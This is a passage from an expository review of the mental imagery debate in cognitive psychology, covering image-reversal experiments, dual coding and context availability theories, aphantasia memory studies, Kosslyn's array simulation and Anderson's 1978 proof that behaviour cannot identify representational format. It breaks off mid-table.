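Finke and colleagues still had to explain why the duck–rabbit did not reverse. Seeing the other animal means reassigning front and back for every part at once, whereas the umbrella instructions had already specified which way each part pointed. They suggested that an early, automatic stage of vision makes such reversals, and that mental images enter the visual system only after that stage. This is hard to reconcile with the rivalry experiments, which suggest that imagery affects fairly early stages.

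Other researchers found that people could reverse the duck–rabbit with help. In 1991, Ira Hyman and Ulric Neisser told 20 people to treat the back of the animal's head as the front of a different animal's head, and 11 succeeded. In *Mental images can be ambiguous* (1992), Peterson, Kihlstrom and colleagues distinguished reversals that change an object's front or top from those that only give its parts a new meaning. The first kind occurred mainly after a hint or a suitable example, while the second was common in all conditions. Chambers and Reisberg's practice figures may have taught people the wrong kind of reversal.

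Brandimonte and Gerbino (1993), in *Mental image reversal and verbal recoding*, suspected that people name the animal they see in the duck–rabbit immediately and later rebuild the image from the name. To prevent this, they had adults repeat "la-la" while looking at the figure for two seconds. With Hyman and Neisser's hint, 13 of 20 people then saw the other animal in their mental image, compared with 5 of 20 who had stayed silent. Without a hint, the numbers were 8 and 1. Saying "la-la" later, while searching the image, made no difference. Saying "la-la" also made almost no difference to six-year-olds, who are thought to rely less on naming what they see.

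The labels can't be the whole explanation, because Chambers and Reisberg's silent participants remembered the shape well enough to draw it. Still, the results show that the original failure depended on how people had studied the figure and was not a fixed limit of imagery.

Pylyshyn accepts that people sometimes reinterpret mental images but doubts that the process resembles seeing. In Peterson's experiments, people found many interpretations that hardly anyone reports when looking at the real figures. Counting only the usual interpretations halved the number of people who succeeded at giving the parts new meanings. Pylyshyn compares the unusual interpretations to what people read into inkblots. People's dependence on hints also suggests to him that they were working out an answer rather than seeing it.

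### Upside-down figures

*Reinterpretation in visual imagery is possible without visual cues* (Kamermans, Pouw and colleagues, 2017) points out another problem with most of these studies. Participants practiced with ambiguous figures before they saw the test figure, so they may have looked for a second interpretation while that figure was still in view.

Mast and Kosslyn (2002), in *Visual mental images can be ambiguous*, avoided this by not telling people in advance what the study was about. They used a drawing of a young woman that becomes an old woman when turned upside down. Of 44 people, 8 noticed the second face while memorizing the drawing, 16 found it after rotating their image, and 20 never did. People who were good at rotating images in a separate test were much more likely to succeed, while other imagery skills made little difference. Some people may therefore have failed because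 they had trouble rotating the image, which would not be evidence about its format.

However, participants could see fragments of the drawing while they searched their image. People who saw only the fragments picked the right interpretation from a list no more often than chance, but they all said the fragments might show a face, which is a considerable clue.

Kamermans and colleagues removed the fragments and waited until people had memorized the test figures before explaining ambiguous figures. Each test figure was an animal that became a different animal when turned upside down. Of the 36 people who had seen only one animal, 11 found the other in their image. Six of 9 people reinterpreted the figure that could be a swan or an elephant, compared with only 5 of 27 for the other two figures. A swan's neck may simply suggest a trunk, in which case people were inferring the second animal more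 than seeing it.

Slezak (1992), in *When Can Visual Images Be Re-Interpreted?*, found much lower success rates with figures that change identity after a quarter turn, such as a duckling that becomes a rabbit. People notice the rabbit immediately when they turn the actual drawing. Participants who memorized all the figures before learning the task found the second object in their mental images in only 8 of 100 trials. Almost all of these successes involved two figures that participants said made the second object obvious. Even after studying one figure for three minutes, people succeeded on only 2 of 23 trials. Many described the rotated duckling as "a duckling on its back".

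Slezak thinks that reinterpretation experiments, unlike response times, can distinguish between the two sides' theories. A pictorial theory predicts that reinterpreting an image will be easy, while a theory of abstract, already interpreted representations predicts that it will be hard. He rejects Anderson's claim that behavior can't decide between them, though he concedes that either side can blame a failed prediction on some additional assumption.

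### What a fair test would have to rule out

A fair test would first have to make sure that people did not notice the second interpretation while looking at the figure. Asking them may not be enough, because people can process a second meaning without being aware of it. For example, people who hear "bug" in a sentence about insects are briefly quicker to read "spy". Pylyshyn suggests that vision may likewise compute and store both versions of an ambiguous figure, so that people later only have to choose between them. Having people build the image from spoken instructions avoids this problem but makes them more likely to infer the new pattern from its parts. The pattern should therefore be hard to guess from the parts but easy to see in a drawing.

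Pylyshyn's criterion seems too strict, because he would count only reorganizations that early vision makes automatically, such as the reversal of a line-drawn cube. People also find parallelograms in a drawn star by attending to different lines, and a depictive theory predicts that they can do the same with an image. It is more useful to compare which discoveries are easy and which are hard in imagery and in perception. *Explicit and implicit properties in visual mental imagery* (2008) made this comparison with capital letters. People could detect properties of imagined letters that others rarely mention when describing the letters, and the difference in difficulty between these and commonly mentioned properties was similar for imagined and visible letters.

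Even a perfect result would show only that people keep enough geometric information to find an unexpected shape. The second checkerboard machine could replace its grid with a list of propositions giving each checker's row and column, and still work out later that the checkers had formed a plus sign.

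## Memory for concrete and abstract words

Before psychologists timed people scanning and rotating mental images, the main evidence about imagery came from studies of memory. People remember concrete words like "house" better than abstract ones like "truth", and they remember pictures better than words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dual Coding and Common Coding Theories of Memory*, most psychologists in the 1960s thought memory depended on words and silent speech. Allan Paivio developed dual coding theory to explain why images also seemed to help people remember.

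### Two chances to remember a word

In Paivio's theory, the mind has separate but connected systems for words and images. "Images" include sounds, actions and bodily feelings as well as sights. *Dual Coding Theory and Education* (Clark and Paivio, 1991) describes two kinds of connections. Referential connections join words to images, so that people can picture a thing when they hear its name, or name it when they see it. Associative connections join words to other words and images to other images. An image of a book resembles the book, whereas "book" and the French "livre" are arbitrary labels for it.

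A concrete word such as "book" easily brings an image to mind, so it can leave a trace in both systems. An abstract word such as "ability" is more likely to leave only a verbal trace. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose someone has a 0.4 chance of recalling a word from its verbal trace and a 0.3 chance of recalling it from an image. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one trace works is

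1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.3) = 1 − 0.42 = 0.58

An abstract word with only the verbal trace would have a 0.4 chance of being remembered. The advantage for concrete words would be smaller if both traces tended to fail together, for example because the person was not paying attention when the word came up.

The theory does not require people to form an image of every concrete word. Clark and Paivio think the likelihood of an image depends on the word, the instructions and the person, since some people form images easily and others rarely do.

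### The evidence from words and pictures

Both children and adults remember concrete words better than abstract ones, whether the words appear in pairs, sentences or lists of unrelated words. *Context availability and the recall of abstract and concrete words* (Schwanenflugel, Akin and Luh, 1992) describes imageability, people's ratings of how easily a word evokes an image, as one of the most powerful predictors of recall. But words that are easy to picture also tend to be easy to think about in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that images cause the advantage.

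Dual coding theory explains why people remember pictures better than words by assuming that people spontaneously name what they see (Roberts, MacLeod and Fernandes, 2023, *Symbol superiority*). A picture then leaves both an image and a name in memory, while a written word often leaves only a verbal trace. Paivio and Kalman Csapo supported this explanation in 1969 by showing pictures too quickly for people to name them, which eliminated the pictures' advantage in free recall. Roberts and colleagues found that people also remember symbols such as $ better than the words for them.

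People report more imagery when told to form images, and many memory techniques use such instructions to help students learn vocabulary. However, the instructions may work by making people think harder about what they are learning. Anderson noted in 1978 that people can remember verbal material about as well as pictures if they process its meaning deeply enough. Pictures also lose much of their advantage when people can't make sense of them. For example, people remember faces better than snowflakes. Anderson thought imagery theorists were by then relying less on memory experiments and more on experiments like mental rotation.

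### One network instead of two systems

Anderson and Gordon Bower had proposed a rival theory in 1973, in which a single memory stores everything as propositions. In this theory, concrete words are easier to recall because they belong to richer networks of propositions, which give people more ways to retrieve them. The calculation above also applies to such a network, without an image system. If the chances of reaching a word through two separate links are 0.4 and 0.3, the chance of recalling it is still 0.58.

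Anderson and Bower argued that memory must use propositions because people tend to remember what a sentence meant but not its exact wording, such as whether it was active or passive. Anderson later admitted that a picture of a boy hitting a girl would also preserve the meaning without the wording. He also withdrew an argument based on people's poor memory for pictures of snowflakes, since people may store the pictures but need meaningful labels to retrieve them.

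A single format is simpler than two, which counts in favor of the propositional theory. Paivio replied that a single-format theory needs more kinds of processes to explain the same results. According to the encyclopedia, he makes a strong case that dual coding theory accounts better for the range of evidence, though its interpretation remains controversial.

### Finding a context for a word

Context availability theory, which Paula Schwanenflugel and others developed in the 1980s, explains the advantage of concrete words without appealing to mental images. It assumes that people understand and remember a word by relating it to a situation they know. Taylor, Francis and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanisms of word concreteness effects in explicit memory*, give the example of "microscope", which comes up almost only in scientific settings. "Boredom" could come up in a traffic jam, a dull lecture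 or a waiting line, so its link to each situation is weaker and people find it harder to think of one.

If this is right, concrete words should lose their advantage when people can find a context for both kinds of words equally easily, and in some tasks they do. In *Context availability and lexical decisions for abstract and concrete words* (Schwanenflugel, Harnishfeger and Stowe, 1988), people took equally long to recognize concrete and abstract items as real words when the two sets had similar ratings for how easy it was to think of a context. In *Context and the Recallability of Concrete and Abstract Sentences* (Wattenmaker and Shoben, 1987), people recalled more concrete than abstract sentences when the order was random, but recalled both kinds equally well when the sentences formed a coherent paragraph.

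Recall of single-word lists is harder to explain with the theory. In their 1992 study, Schwanenflugel and colleagues read lists of 14 words to 80 students, who took a 15-minute vocabulary test before recalling the list. On some lists, the concrete and abstract words came from the 1988 study and had similar context ratings. The students still recalled 32.2% of the concrete words on these lists and only 20.1% of the abstract ones. When the concrete words also had higher context ratings, as they usually do, the figures were 38.9% and 19.6%.

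A second experiment, with 96 students, tested whether people form images automatically. While listening to the list, one group rated how easily they could think of a context for each word, another rated how easily they could form an image, and a third tried to memorize the words. The table gives the percentage of words that each group recalled from the sets with similar context ratings.

| Task while listening | Concrete words | Abstract words |
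|---|---|---|
| Rating ease of context | 29.9% | 33.9% |
| Rating ease of imagery | 39.3% | 30.4% |
| Memorizing | 47.3% | 34.8% |

Concrete words had an advantage only in the second and third groups. Schwanenflugel and colleagues concluded that people form images when they think it will help rather than every time they hear a concrete word. This is compatible with dual coding theory, but not with a version in which the image is an inseparable part of the word's meaning. *Characterizing Strategy Use During the Performance of Hippocampal-Dependent Tasks* also found that strategy depends on the material. When people learned pairs of concrete words, about 75% of their main strategies involved visual images, most often of whole scenes. For pairs of abstract words, they mostly used verbal strategies.

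The third experiment is less convincing. Schwanenflugel and colleagues asked 80 students which strategies they had used. Among words with similar context ratings, only the students who reported forming images recalled reliably more concrete words than abstract ones. But this was because they recalled fewer abstract words than the other students (13.5% compared with 22.1%), while recall of concrete words was almost the same (23.7% and 23.8%). If images had provided an extra trace, they should have improved recall of the concrete words. The students had also chosen their own strategies, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the overall test for an effect of strategy on this pattern was not significant.

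To provide the missing context, Taylor and colleagues had 72 students read words aloud, either alone or at the end of a sentence. Some sentences made the last word easy to predict, like one about a couple who fell in "love". These sentences should have helped abstract words most, but concrete words kept their advantage overall. The advantage disappeared only for less common words in the predictable sentences. In a recognition test with 96 other students, the sentences did not reduce the advantage. Ease of context therefore seems to matter more for understanding words and recalling connected text than for recalling individual words.

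### What else differs between the words

Concrete and abstract words differ in more than how easily people can picture them or find a context for them. *Defining a Conceptual Topography of Word Concreteness* compares 750 English words on properties that include emotion, sensation and magnitude. Two word lists with similar context ratings could still differ on one of these properties, and experimenters could mistake its effect for an effect of imagery.

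People can also learn much about an abstract word from how others use it. *The meaning of 'life' and other abstract words* describes computational models that build representations of words from statistical patterns in language. Such a representation could contain a lot of information without including an image, so a theory of memory should not treat abstract words merely as concrete words that lack an image.

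Evidence from brain damage fits dual coding theory, but it also fits other theories. *An ALE meta-analytical review of the neural correlates of abstract and concrete words* reports that the advantage of concrete words is larger in people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. Dual coding theory would explain this if these people could fall back on an intact image system. But the review also lists theories in which concrete words have more semantic features or more contextual support. A word with more features might also survive damage better, whatever the format of those features.

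Brain imaging suggests that concrete nouns involve more than the language system. *Towards theoretically understanding how long-term memory semantics can support working memory performance* describes a study that found three factors behind the brain's responses to such nouns: whether people can handle the thing, eat it or shelter in it. The responses occurred in areas also active during tasks without language. However, being useful for shelter is not a visual property like shape or color, so any nonverbal information these nouns carry need not be a picture.

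### Memory in people who report no images

People with aphantasia, who report that they can't form mental images at will, offer a more direct test. If remembering a picture depends on calling up an image of it, they should remember pictures no better than words. Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues tested this with 62 people with aphantasia and 69 typical imagers, in a study summarized on the Aphantasia Network's *Challenging Dual-Coding Theory* (2026) page. Participants saw line drawings, familiar symbols and written names for two seconds each, but never both a picture and its name. They then typed everything they could recall.

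People with aphantasia and typical imagers both remembered pictures better than names, by about the same margin. Typical imagers did clearly better than people with aphantasia only on pictures, so imagery may still have helped them a little. People with aphantasia also remembered symbols better than pictures, while typical imagers remembered the two equally well. Bainbridge and colleagues think pictures and symbols are easier to remember than words because they are more distinctive in appearance and meaning.

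*Challenging Dual-Coding Theory* also considers ways to revise the theory. The second code might help mainly when people store a picture, not when they recall it, or it might include imagined movements as well as visual images. These revisions could save the theory, but they would also make it harder to test. If theorists allow a visual code that people cannot experience as an image, they can no longer conclude that people who report no imagery lack a second code.

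A task that depended more on appearance gave a different result. In *Impact of imagery deficit on word-based object colour retrieval*, Cui, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people with aphantasia and 22 typical imagers objects or their names in unusual colors, such as a yellow elephant or the word for "banana" written in blue. Participants later judged whether colors matched the ones they had seen. Learning from pictures helped the typical imagers when the test used words, but it did not help the people with aphantasia, who were equally accurate but less efficient. Cui and colleagues interpret this as support for dual coding theory.

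The two studies are compatible if imagery helps people retrieve details of how something looked but isn't necessary for remembering that they saw it. Someone can remember "elephant", or even "yellow elephant", as words. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* similarly reports that people with aphantasia perform normally on simple working memory tasks but worse when they must remember fine visual differences. They also do worse at remembering events from their own lives, though two recent studies found no problem remembering where objects were.

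Other effects may not appear in a memory score. Wittmann and Şatırer, in *Decreased associative processing and memory confidence in aphantasia*, found no overall difference in memory performance between people with aphantasia and a control group. But those with aphantasia were less often confident in their correct answers and made fewer connections between the things they were learning.

Phillips argues in *Aphantasia reimagined* that many people with aphantasia lack images of how objects look but still have spatial imagery. If so, they may have a second, nonverbal code, which would explain their good memory for locations. That code could be a map-like layout or a list of coordinates.

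### One code or two

The number of codes is a separate question from their format, although researchers have often confused the two. According to the encyclopedia, dual coding theory can be combined with a propositional theory of imagery, as George Baylor and David Kieras did in the 1970s. Conversely, the philosophers Berkeley and Hume thought that all ideas were images, which amounts to a single, picture-like code.

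Memory experiments can at least help with the first question. *Concreteness and semantic repetition* (Clark, 1984) works out what different theories predict when a list contains two words with the same meaning. In dual coding theory, concrete synonyms like "sofa" and "couch" activate the same image, so hearing both should help memory in much the same way as hearing one of them twice. Abstract synonyms like "error" and "mistake" share no image, so hearing one should not help people remember the other. A theory with one store of concepts predicts a benefit for both kinds of synonyms, and a purely verbal theory predicts little or none for either.

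Paivio, Clark and Lambert (1988) extended this reasoning to translations in bilingual people. They cited evidence that people's free associations to synonyms and translations are more similar when the words are concrete, as expected if such words share an image. But a propositional network could also connect "sofa" to "couch" more closely than "error" to "mistake", because "sofa" and "couch" name the same piece of furniture. Anderson thought that behavior, together with simplicity and efficiency, might eventually settle whether there are one or two codes.

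He did not think they could settle whether a second code is pictorial. The image system could store the book as an array of points or as a list of propositions about its shape and color. In either case, if that record is separate from the word and gives a 0.3 chance of recall, the person will recall "book" 58% of the time.

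## The array model and the definition of depiction

Kosslyn and Shwartz made the idea of an inner array precise in *A Simulation of Visual Imagery* (1977), which describes a computer program that forms images and answers questions about them. The program's "surface" level is the image itself, a pattern of points in an array, which the program draws from information stored at its "deep" level. Kosslyn and colleagues described a fuller version in 1979. The program showed that a picture theory could be precise enough to run on a computer, but it left open what makes an array of numbers a picture.

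### Stored files and a surface matrix

The array, or surface matrix, stands for what Kosslyn called the visual buffer, a spatial medium that he thought people use for both seeing and imagining. The program forms an image by filling some of the matrix's cells. Kosslyn and colleagues chose the matrix's properties to fit their experiments. It has a limited size, so a large image runs over the edge, and a limited number of cells, so a small image loses detail. Cells near the center are the most active. An image starts to fade as soon as it appears, so the first parts of a complex image may be gone before the program has refreshed the last.

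Long-term memory contains two kinds of files about an object. One records its appearance as a list of points, each with a distance r from a center and an angle θ. To draw the object at s times its stored size, turned by an angle φ and centered on (x₀, y₀), the program can put each point at

x = x₀ + s·r·cos(θ + φ)

y = y₀ + s·r·sin(θ + φ)

If two points lie in the same direction at distances of 4 and 5 cells, they are only half a cell apart at half size. They may then land in the same cell, which makes the detail disappear. The other kind of file lists facts in propositional form, such as which parts the object has, where each part attaches and how to recognize it.

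Both kinds of files are based on experiments on how people form images. In one, people took longer to picture an animal if they had studied its parts on five separate pages than if they had seen it whole. In another, people looked at a block of 18 letters and only afterwards heard it described as "three rows of six" or "six columns of three". Those who heard the second description, which has more units, took longer to picture the letters. People therefore seem to assemble images from stored parts, partly by following descriptions. A propositional theory can also explain these results, since retrieving each part would take time under that theory too.

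Kosslyn and colleagues did not claim that brains store angles and distances in this way. They took the matrix more seriously, but the computer scientist Thomas Moran pointed out that they had not settled how fine it was. If it had 500 rows and 500 columns, people's images should be much more precise than they are. For example, most people can't tell by picturing a triangle with sides of 4, 5 and 6 whether its largest angle is more or less than 90°. (It is about 83°, since its cosine is (16 + 25 − 36)/40 = 0.125.) A coarse matrix would explain the imprecision, but it would also make images hard to rotate without distortion.

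### Does a car have a front tire?

The program would answer this question roughly as follows.

1. A routine called PICTURE reads the file for the car's body and draws an outline in the matrix, without details.
2. LOOKFOR, which manages the search, looks up the relative size of a tire and works out how dense the points must be for a tire to be visible. If the image is too small, ZOOM moves the points outward, and if it is too large, PAN pulls them in. SCAN can slide the image until the right region is in the center.
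3. FIND tests the region for the pattern of points that a tire would make. The outline has no tires yet, so the tests fail.
4. The program consults its facts and learns that a front tire goes "in and under" the front wheelwell. FIND locates the wheelwell, PUT calculates how large the tire should be and where it goes, and PICTURE draws it.
5. FIND repeats its tests. This time they succeed, and the program answers yes.

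This explains why people take longer to find parts on small images, which need zooming first. It also explains why small images are quicker to form, since the program leaves out the tire if FIND can't detect the wheelwell.

However, the program can draw the tire only because its list of facts already includes one, so it could have answered without an image. The psychologist John Antrobus argued that an image is useful only if the array yields information that was not available in long-term memory. A better example is the question of whether a horse's knees are higher than the tip of its tail, which people say they can answer only by picturing the horse. The program could compare the two places in the matrix without having stored the answer.

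### What makes two cells neighbors

People usually think of a matrix as a table with rows and columns, but a computer does not have to store it that way. Take a small ring with a hole in the middle:

```
1 1 1
1 0 1
1 1 1
```

A computer might store this as nine values in a single line, 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1, with the cell in row i and column j at position 3(i − 1) + j. The top left cell is at position 1, and the cell below it is at position 4. The top right cell is at position 3, so it is next to that lower cell in the line, though the two are on opposite sides of the ring. The nine positions need not even be physically close together in the machine, so two cells are neighbors only because the program treats them as neighbors.

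In a 1994 passage that Pylyshyn quotes, Kosslyn describes a depictive representation as a pattern of points in a space. The space can be physical, like a page, or "functional", like an array that works as a space only because of how a program reads it. As Kosslyn had said before, the representation's parts and their spatial relations must correspond to those of the object. The representation must also have a size and an orientation, and make the shape of any empty space available.

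The ring in the matrix meets these conditions. But suppose the program instead stores a list of the filled cells, in no particular order:

(3, 2), (1, 1), (2, 3), (1, 3), (3, 3), (2, 1), (1, 2), (3, 1)

Each entry amounts to a proposition, such as "the cell in row 3, column 2 is filled", which can be true or false. The list can still meet the definition. The top of the ring corresponds to the three entries that begin with 1. The distance between two entries is

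√[(i₁ − i₂)² + (j₁ − j₂)²]

which puts opposite corners √8, or about 2.8, cells apart, just as in the matrix. The ring also has a definite size and orientation. To find the hole, the program can check which cells are missing from the list and discover that (2, 2) is empty, with filled cells all around it.

A programmer could write a routine that takes a row and a column and returns 1 if that cell is on the list and 0 if it isn't. Every other routine would then get the same answers from the list as from the matrix. Only the speed would differ, because the program can look up a cell of the matrix in one step but may have to search all eight entries of the list.

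The functional definition applies to a data structure together with the operations that read it. It excludes some representations, such as ON (BOX, BALL), because no reading procedure could recover the ball's size or exact position from that expression. But it does not distinguish pictures from propositions that specify locations.

Antrobus raised a similar objection, and Kosslyn and colleagues replied that a list of filled and unfilled cells would not reveal which picture was on a screen. This reply is weak because a program that reads a matrix one cell at a time doesn't find a ring in it either until it works out how the cells are related. Moran concluded that the distinction between depicting and describing was not fruitful. Propositional data structures range from close imitations of an array to very abstract descriptions, and he thought psychologists should look for the ones that fit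 the evidence.

### Literal space or functional space

Pylyshyn turned this difficulty into a dilemma. If an image occupies a real surface in the brain, and something moves across that surface at a steady speed, physics guarantees that longer distances take longer. But no law of nature makes a system take longer to get from one representation to another because the places they represent are farther apart. Pylyshyn offered his pocket calculator as a counterexample.

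If the space is only functional, the theorist has to add a rule that attention must pass through the cells in between. The theorist could equally add that rule to a list of names, so that getting from "hut" to "well" means going through every name between them. Pylyshyn admits that this would be ad hoc, but thinks the rule for the matrix is just as ad hoc. Both rules would make sense as simulations of a real surface, but then the real surface explains the response times, and someone has to find it in the brain.

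The program's gradual transformations illustrate the problem. Hinton reports that Kosslyn and Shwartz had explained them as necessary because the program moves points one after another, so a large step would open a noticeable gap in the image. In 1979 Kosslyn and colleagues gave other reasons. Small steps let the program check when to stop, and they cause smaller distortions, which are easier to repair. These are sensible reasons to design a program this way, but the array itself does not require small steps.

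The program can also erase an image and redraw it somewhere else, which Kosslyn and colleagues called a "blink". If sliding an image takes 20 milliseconds per cell and a blink always takes 200, for example, sliding is faster for distances under 10 cells. Kosslyn and colleagues reported this kind of crossover, with sliding faster over short distances and blinking faster over long ones. Pylyshyn objected that the blink was a free parameter that could accommodate any result in which distance made no difference. He also thought that a routine that could choose between the two operations could produce the response times without a display. That seems too dismissive of the crossover, which is a fairly specific finding, though a list of locations with the same two operations would produce it too.

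The philosopher Kim Sterelny came to a similar conclusion in *The Imagery Debate* (1986), which shares its title with Pylyshyn's 1981 paper. Sterelny argued that Kosslyn had no satisfactory account of depiction, and that in making picture theories intelligible, his model deprived them of explanatory power. But Sterelny found the idea that something in the brain might depict intelligible, which leaves the literal version of the theory open as an empirical possibility.

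Kosslyn and colleagues gave two answers in 1979, one of which was that an explanation can be correct at its own level. They argued that even if the matrix consists of simpler operations that are not spatial, the fact that shape, size and orientation belong to a single spatial structure explains mental rotation. This is a good answer to anyone who demands that the basic operations be spatial, but it does not explain why people have to move through that structure gradually.

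Their other answer was a prediction that beliefs and goals would affect how people construct and transform images, but not the visual buffer. Nobody should be able to make the buffer four-dimensional at will, for example, or choose where it is sharpest. This gives the functional space some content, because it limits what any image can be like. But they admitted that the prediction would be hard to test, since people might imitate a strange space inside an ordinary one, as artists can draw a curved surface on flat paper. Pylyshyn adds that people may fail to imagine a four-dimensional block simply because they don't know what it would look like.

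### Arrays filled with symbols

The matrix in the program only shows where the points of an object are. The philosopher Michael Tye proposed in 1991 that the cells of an image contain symbols. In his account, a cell's position represents a location in the scene, and its symbols describe what is there, such as a color or texture. Kosslyn, William Thompson and Giorgio Ganis, replying to Pylyshyn in 2002, found this kind of hybrid reasonable. They noted that a patch of brain that turned green would not help anyone imagine a green object, because other parts of the brain would still have to read it. They also described a variant in which color information is stored outside the array and points to parts of it.

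Several critics had asked how a flat matrix could explain the rotation of three-dimensional objects. Kosslyn and colleagues answered that images show a scene from one viewpoint, with some objects hiding others, and that a fully three-dimensional array would need simulated light rays and a lens to produce such views. They suggested that long-term memory stores the three-dimensional layout. Each cell of the matrix might also contain symbols for how far away a surface is and how it slopes, as in the "2½-D sketch" that Marr and Nishihara had proposed for vision.

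An array like this is pictorial only in how it represents location, and everything else in it is description. That makes the theory more plausible, but Pylyshyn's dilemma still applies to the locations, because adding "green" to a cell does not determine which cells are next to it.

### Hinton's images without arrays

Hinton had already explained the cube task with structural descriptions, and in a commentary on Kosslyn and colleagues he argued that such descriptions make the array unnecessary. In his theory, memory stores where each part of an object is relative to other parts. To form an image, a person chooses a viewpoint for one part and works out from the stored relations where the others would be from that viewpoint. The person can then calculate new relations from these positions.

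Suppose, with invented figures, that a person remembers a horse's knees as 0.7 meters below the center of its body, the base of its tail as 0.3 meters above the center, and the tip of its tail as 0.8 meters below the base. If the person imagines the center at a height of 1.2 meters, the knees are at 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 meters and the tip of the tail is at 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.7 meters. The person has worked out that the tip is higher than the knees without filling in an array, even though memory contained no comparison between the two.

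Hinton also had an explanation for zooming. Suppose each imagined position can be wrong by up to 0.1 units. If two parts are 0.2 units apart, they may seem to be anywhere from 0 to 0.4 units apart. If the person imagines the object ten times larger, the parts are 2 units apart, and with the same errors they seem to be between 1.8 and 2.2 units apart. On this account, small images are hard to inspect because the errors are large relative to the distances between parts. Hinton admitted he could not say why people find gradual changes easier than sudden ones.

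His main evidence against arrays was that people have trouble dividing up an image in a new way. He asked readers to imagine two equilateral triangles of the same size, one upright and one upside down, with the tip of the upside-down one at the middle of the upright one's base. The triangles overlap, and their outlines also form two parallelograms slanting in opposite directions.

 

As in Reed's experiment with the star, people have trouble finding the parallelograms in their mental image. They can easily imagine the triangles moving apart vertically, but they can't easily imagine the parallelograms moving apart sideways unless they already think of the figure as parallelograms.

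Kosslyn and colleagues replied that images fade, so parts drawn at different times differ in strength, and a shape that cuts across those parts is hard to see. Fading could also explain why the parallelograms are hard to move, since the program must pick out a region before moving it.

They also had evidence against Hinton's theory. Janice Keenan and Robert Moore found that people remembered objects less well when they had imagined them hidden behind something, which Hinton's theory did not predict. Shwartz found that people rotate larger images more slowly. In Hinton's theory, a rotation changes an object's orientation but not its size, so size should not matter. The program, however, has to sweep through every cell the image covers at each step, and an image twice as wide and twice as high covers four times as many cells.

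The size effect is a success for the program, but it depends on the sweep as well as the array. Frederick Hayes-Roth, another commentator, pointed out that engineers had built machines that transform many locations at once. An array that worked this way could rotate large and small images equally fast.

### Wiring that reads the layout

By 2002, Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis had moved the theory from the computer to the brain. In their reply to Pylyshyn, they argued that a theorist cannot stipulate what counts as adjacent in the brain. Some areas of visual cortex form maps of the visual field, and their connections to later areas preserve the layout. On this view, the wiring determines how the brain reads the pattern of activity in these maps, whereas a programmer can read a matrix in any order.

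They also argued that a depictive representation makes an enormous number of spatial relations available at once. In an image of a capital A, the top is as obviously above the crossbar as it is above the left foot. A description that listed each relation separately would soon become long, since even 10 parts form 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. But this argument applies only to descriptions that list relations, because a program can calculate all 45 relations from a short list of the 10 parts' locations.

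The argument from wiring is stronger because its proponents accept the literal side of Pylyshyn's dilemma. It requires evidence that people use these maps when they imagine something and that later areas use the distances on them.

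## Anderson's proof that behavior cannot identify format

In 1978, Anderson concluded that no behavioral experiment could show whether mental images are pictures or propositions. He reviewed the main experiments and found that either format could account for each result if a theorist paired it with suitable processes. He then proved that two formats can always be made to produce the same behavior in this way if they preserve the same distinctions.

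In one of those experiments, from 1975, Paivio asked people which of two things, such as a lamp and a zebra, was larger. They answered faster the more the two differed in size, both when they read the names and when they saw the objects drawn in their true proportions. Paivio took this as evidence that people compare images. Anderson pointed out that a proposition can also specify a size, and that a process comparing two such sizes could take longer when they are close together. Neither format by itself gives a reason to expect this effect. Psychologists expected it because they knew that people take longer to compare visible objects that are close in size.

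### Encoding, transformation and decoding

Because experiments can only test a representation together with its processes, Anderson described a complete model as a set of possible representations and three processes. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus S into an internal representation I, transformation (T) turns one internal representation into another, and decoding (D) turns a representation into a response R:

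E(S) = I₁

T(I₁) = I₂

D(I₂) = R

Anderson counted encoding as part of a theory of representation, because a format means little until one knows what its expressions stand for. The formula give(John, Mary, ball) would normally represent John giving Mary the ball, but under a strange enough theory it could represent "Fred eats pizza". An experimenter observes only the stimuli, the responses and when they occur.

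Suppose that a depictive model M explains some experiment, and that a critic wants to replace its pictures with propositions. The critic's model, M*, has its own encoding E*. To guarantee that M* can imitate M, Anderson needed a one-to-one map f that pairs each picture with a set of propositions. There must also be a procedure f⁻¹ that recovers the picture from the propositions, and the pairs must match what the two models do with the same stimulus. For every stimulus S,

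f⁻¹(E*(S)) = E(S)

Anderson called this condition preservation of internal distinctions. If M represents two stimuli differently, M* must too. ON (BOX, BALL) doesn't meet the condition because it omits the ball's size and exact position, but a longer list of propositions that included them could.

### The proof

The critic can now give M* these processes:

T* = f T f⁻¹

D* = D f⁻¹

The operations apply from right to left. To transform a set of propositions, M* translates them back into a picture, transforms the picture as M would, and translates the result into propositions. If T turns picture I₁ into picture I₂, then M* starts with f(I₁) and gets

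T*(f(I₁)) = f(T(f⁻¹(f(I₁)))) = f(T(I₁)) = f(I₂)

After every step, M* therefore has the propositional counterpart of the picture that M has. When it is time to respond,

D*(f(I₂)) = D(f⁻¹(f(I₂))) = D(I₂) = R

so M* gives the same response. A picture model can imitate a propositional one in the same way.

The condition on f is easier to meet than it looks. One way to compute f is to work back from a representation to a stimulus that would produce it, then encode that stimulus in the other format. Anderson found it hard to imagine the brain encoding anything in a way that would make this impossible. Even a model that stored an exact copy of every stimulus could imitate almost any theory, as long as its later processes performed the computations that the theory assigns to encoding.

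Extending the result to response times requires another assumption. M* goes through one step for each step of M, so the response times will match if the corresponding steps take equally long. But T* has to perform two translations as well as the transformation that T performs. If M needs 28 milliseconds per step, M* must complete all three operations in 28 milliseconds. Anderson assumed that M* could work fast enough. He admitted that knowledge of the brain might rule this out, but thought nobody yet had that knowledge.

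Anderson also expected that theorists would rarely need the assumption. The proof guarantees that some process will give the same results, but a theorist may be able to find a simpler one that does so without translating anything.

### A tilted R in both formats

Anderson illustrated this with Cooper and Shepard's task, in which people decide whether a tilted letter is normal or backward. Suppose the letter is an R tilted 120° counterclockwise, and people mentally turn it upright in steps of 10°.

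In the depictive model, the R is a matrix of 1s and 0s that shows which cells the letter fills. Each step rotates the pattern 10° around its center. After 12 steps, or 120°, the model uses certain features to detect that the letter is upright. Anderson assumed that people can tell a letter is upright before they recognize it. The model then compares the pattern with a stored upright R and answers "normal" if the two match closely enough.

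The propositional model represents the R as a list of statements about its six line segments. Some statements give the lengths of the segments and the angles between them. Others give the direction of each endpoint from the point where the middle bar joins the stem, measured counterclockwise from a line pointing right. The "Upright" column in the table has the directions from Anderson's list, and the other columns follow from it by arithmetic.

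| Point on the letter | Upright | Tilted 120° | After 1 step | After 12 steps | Upright mirror image |
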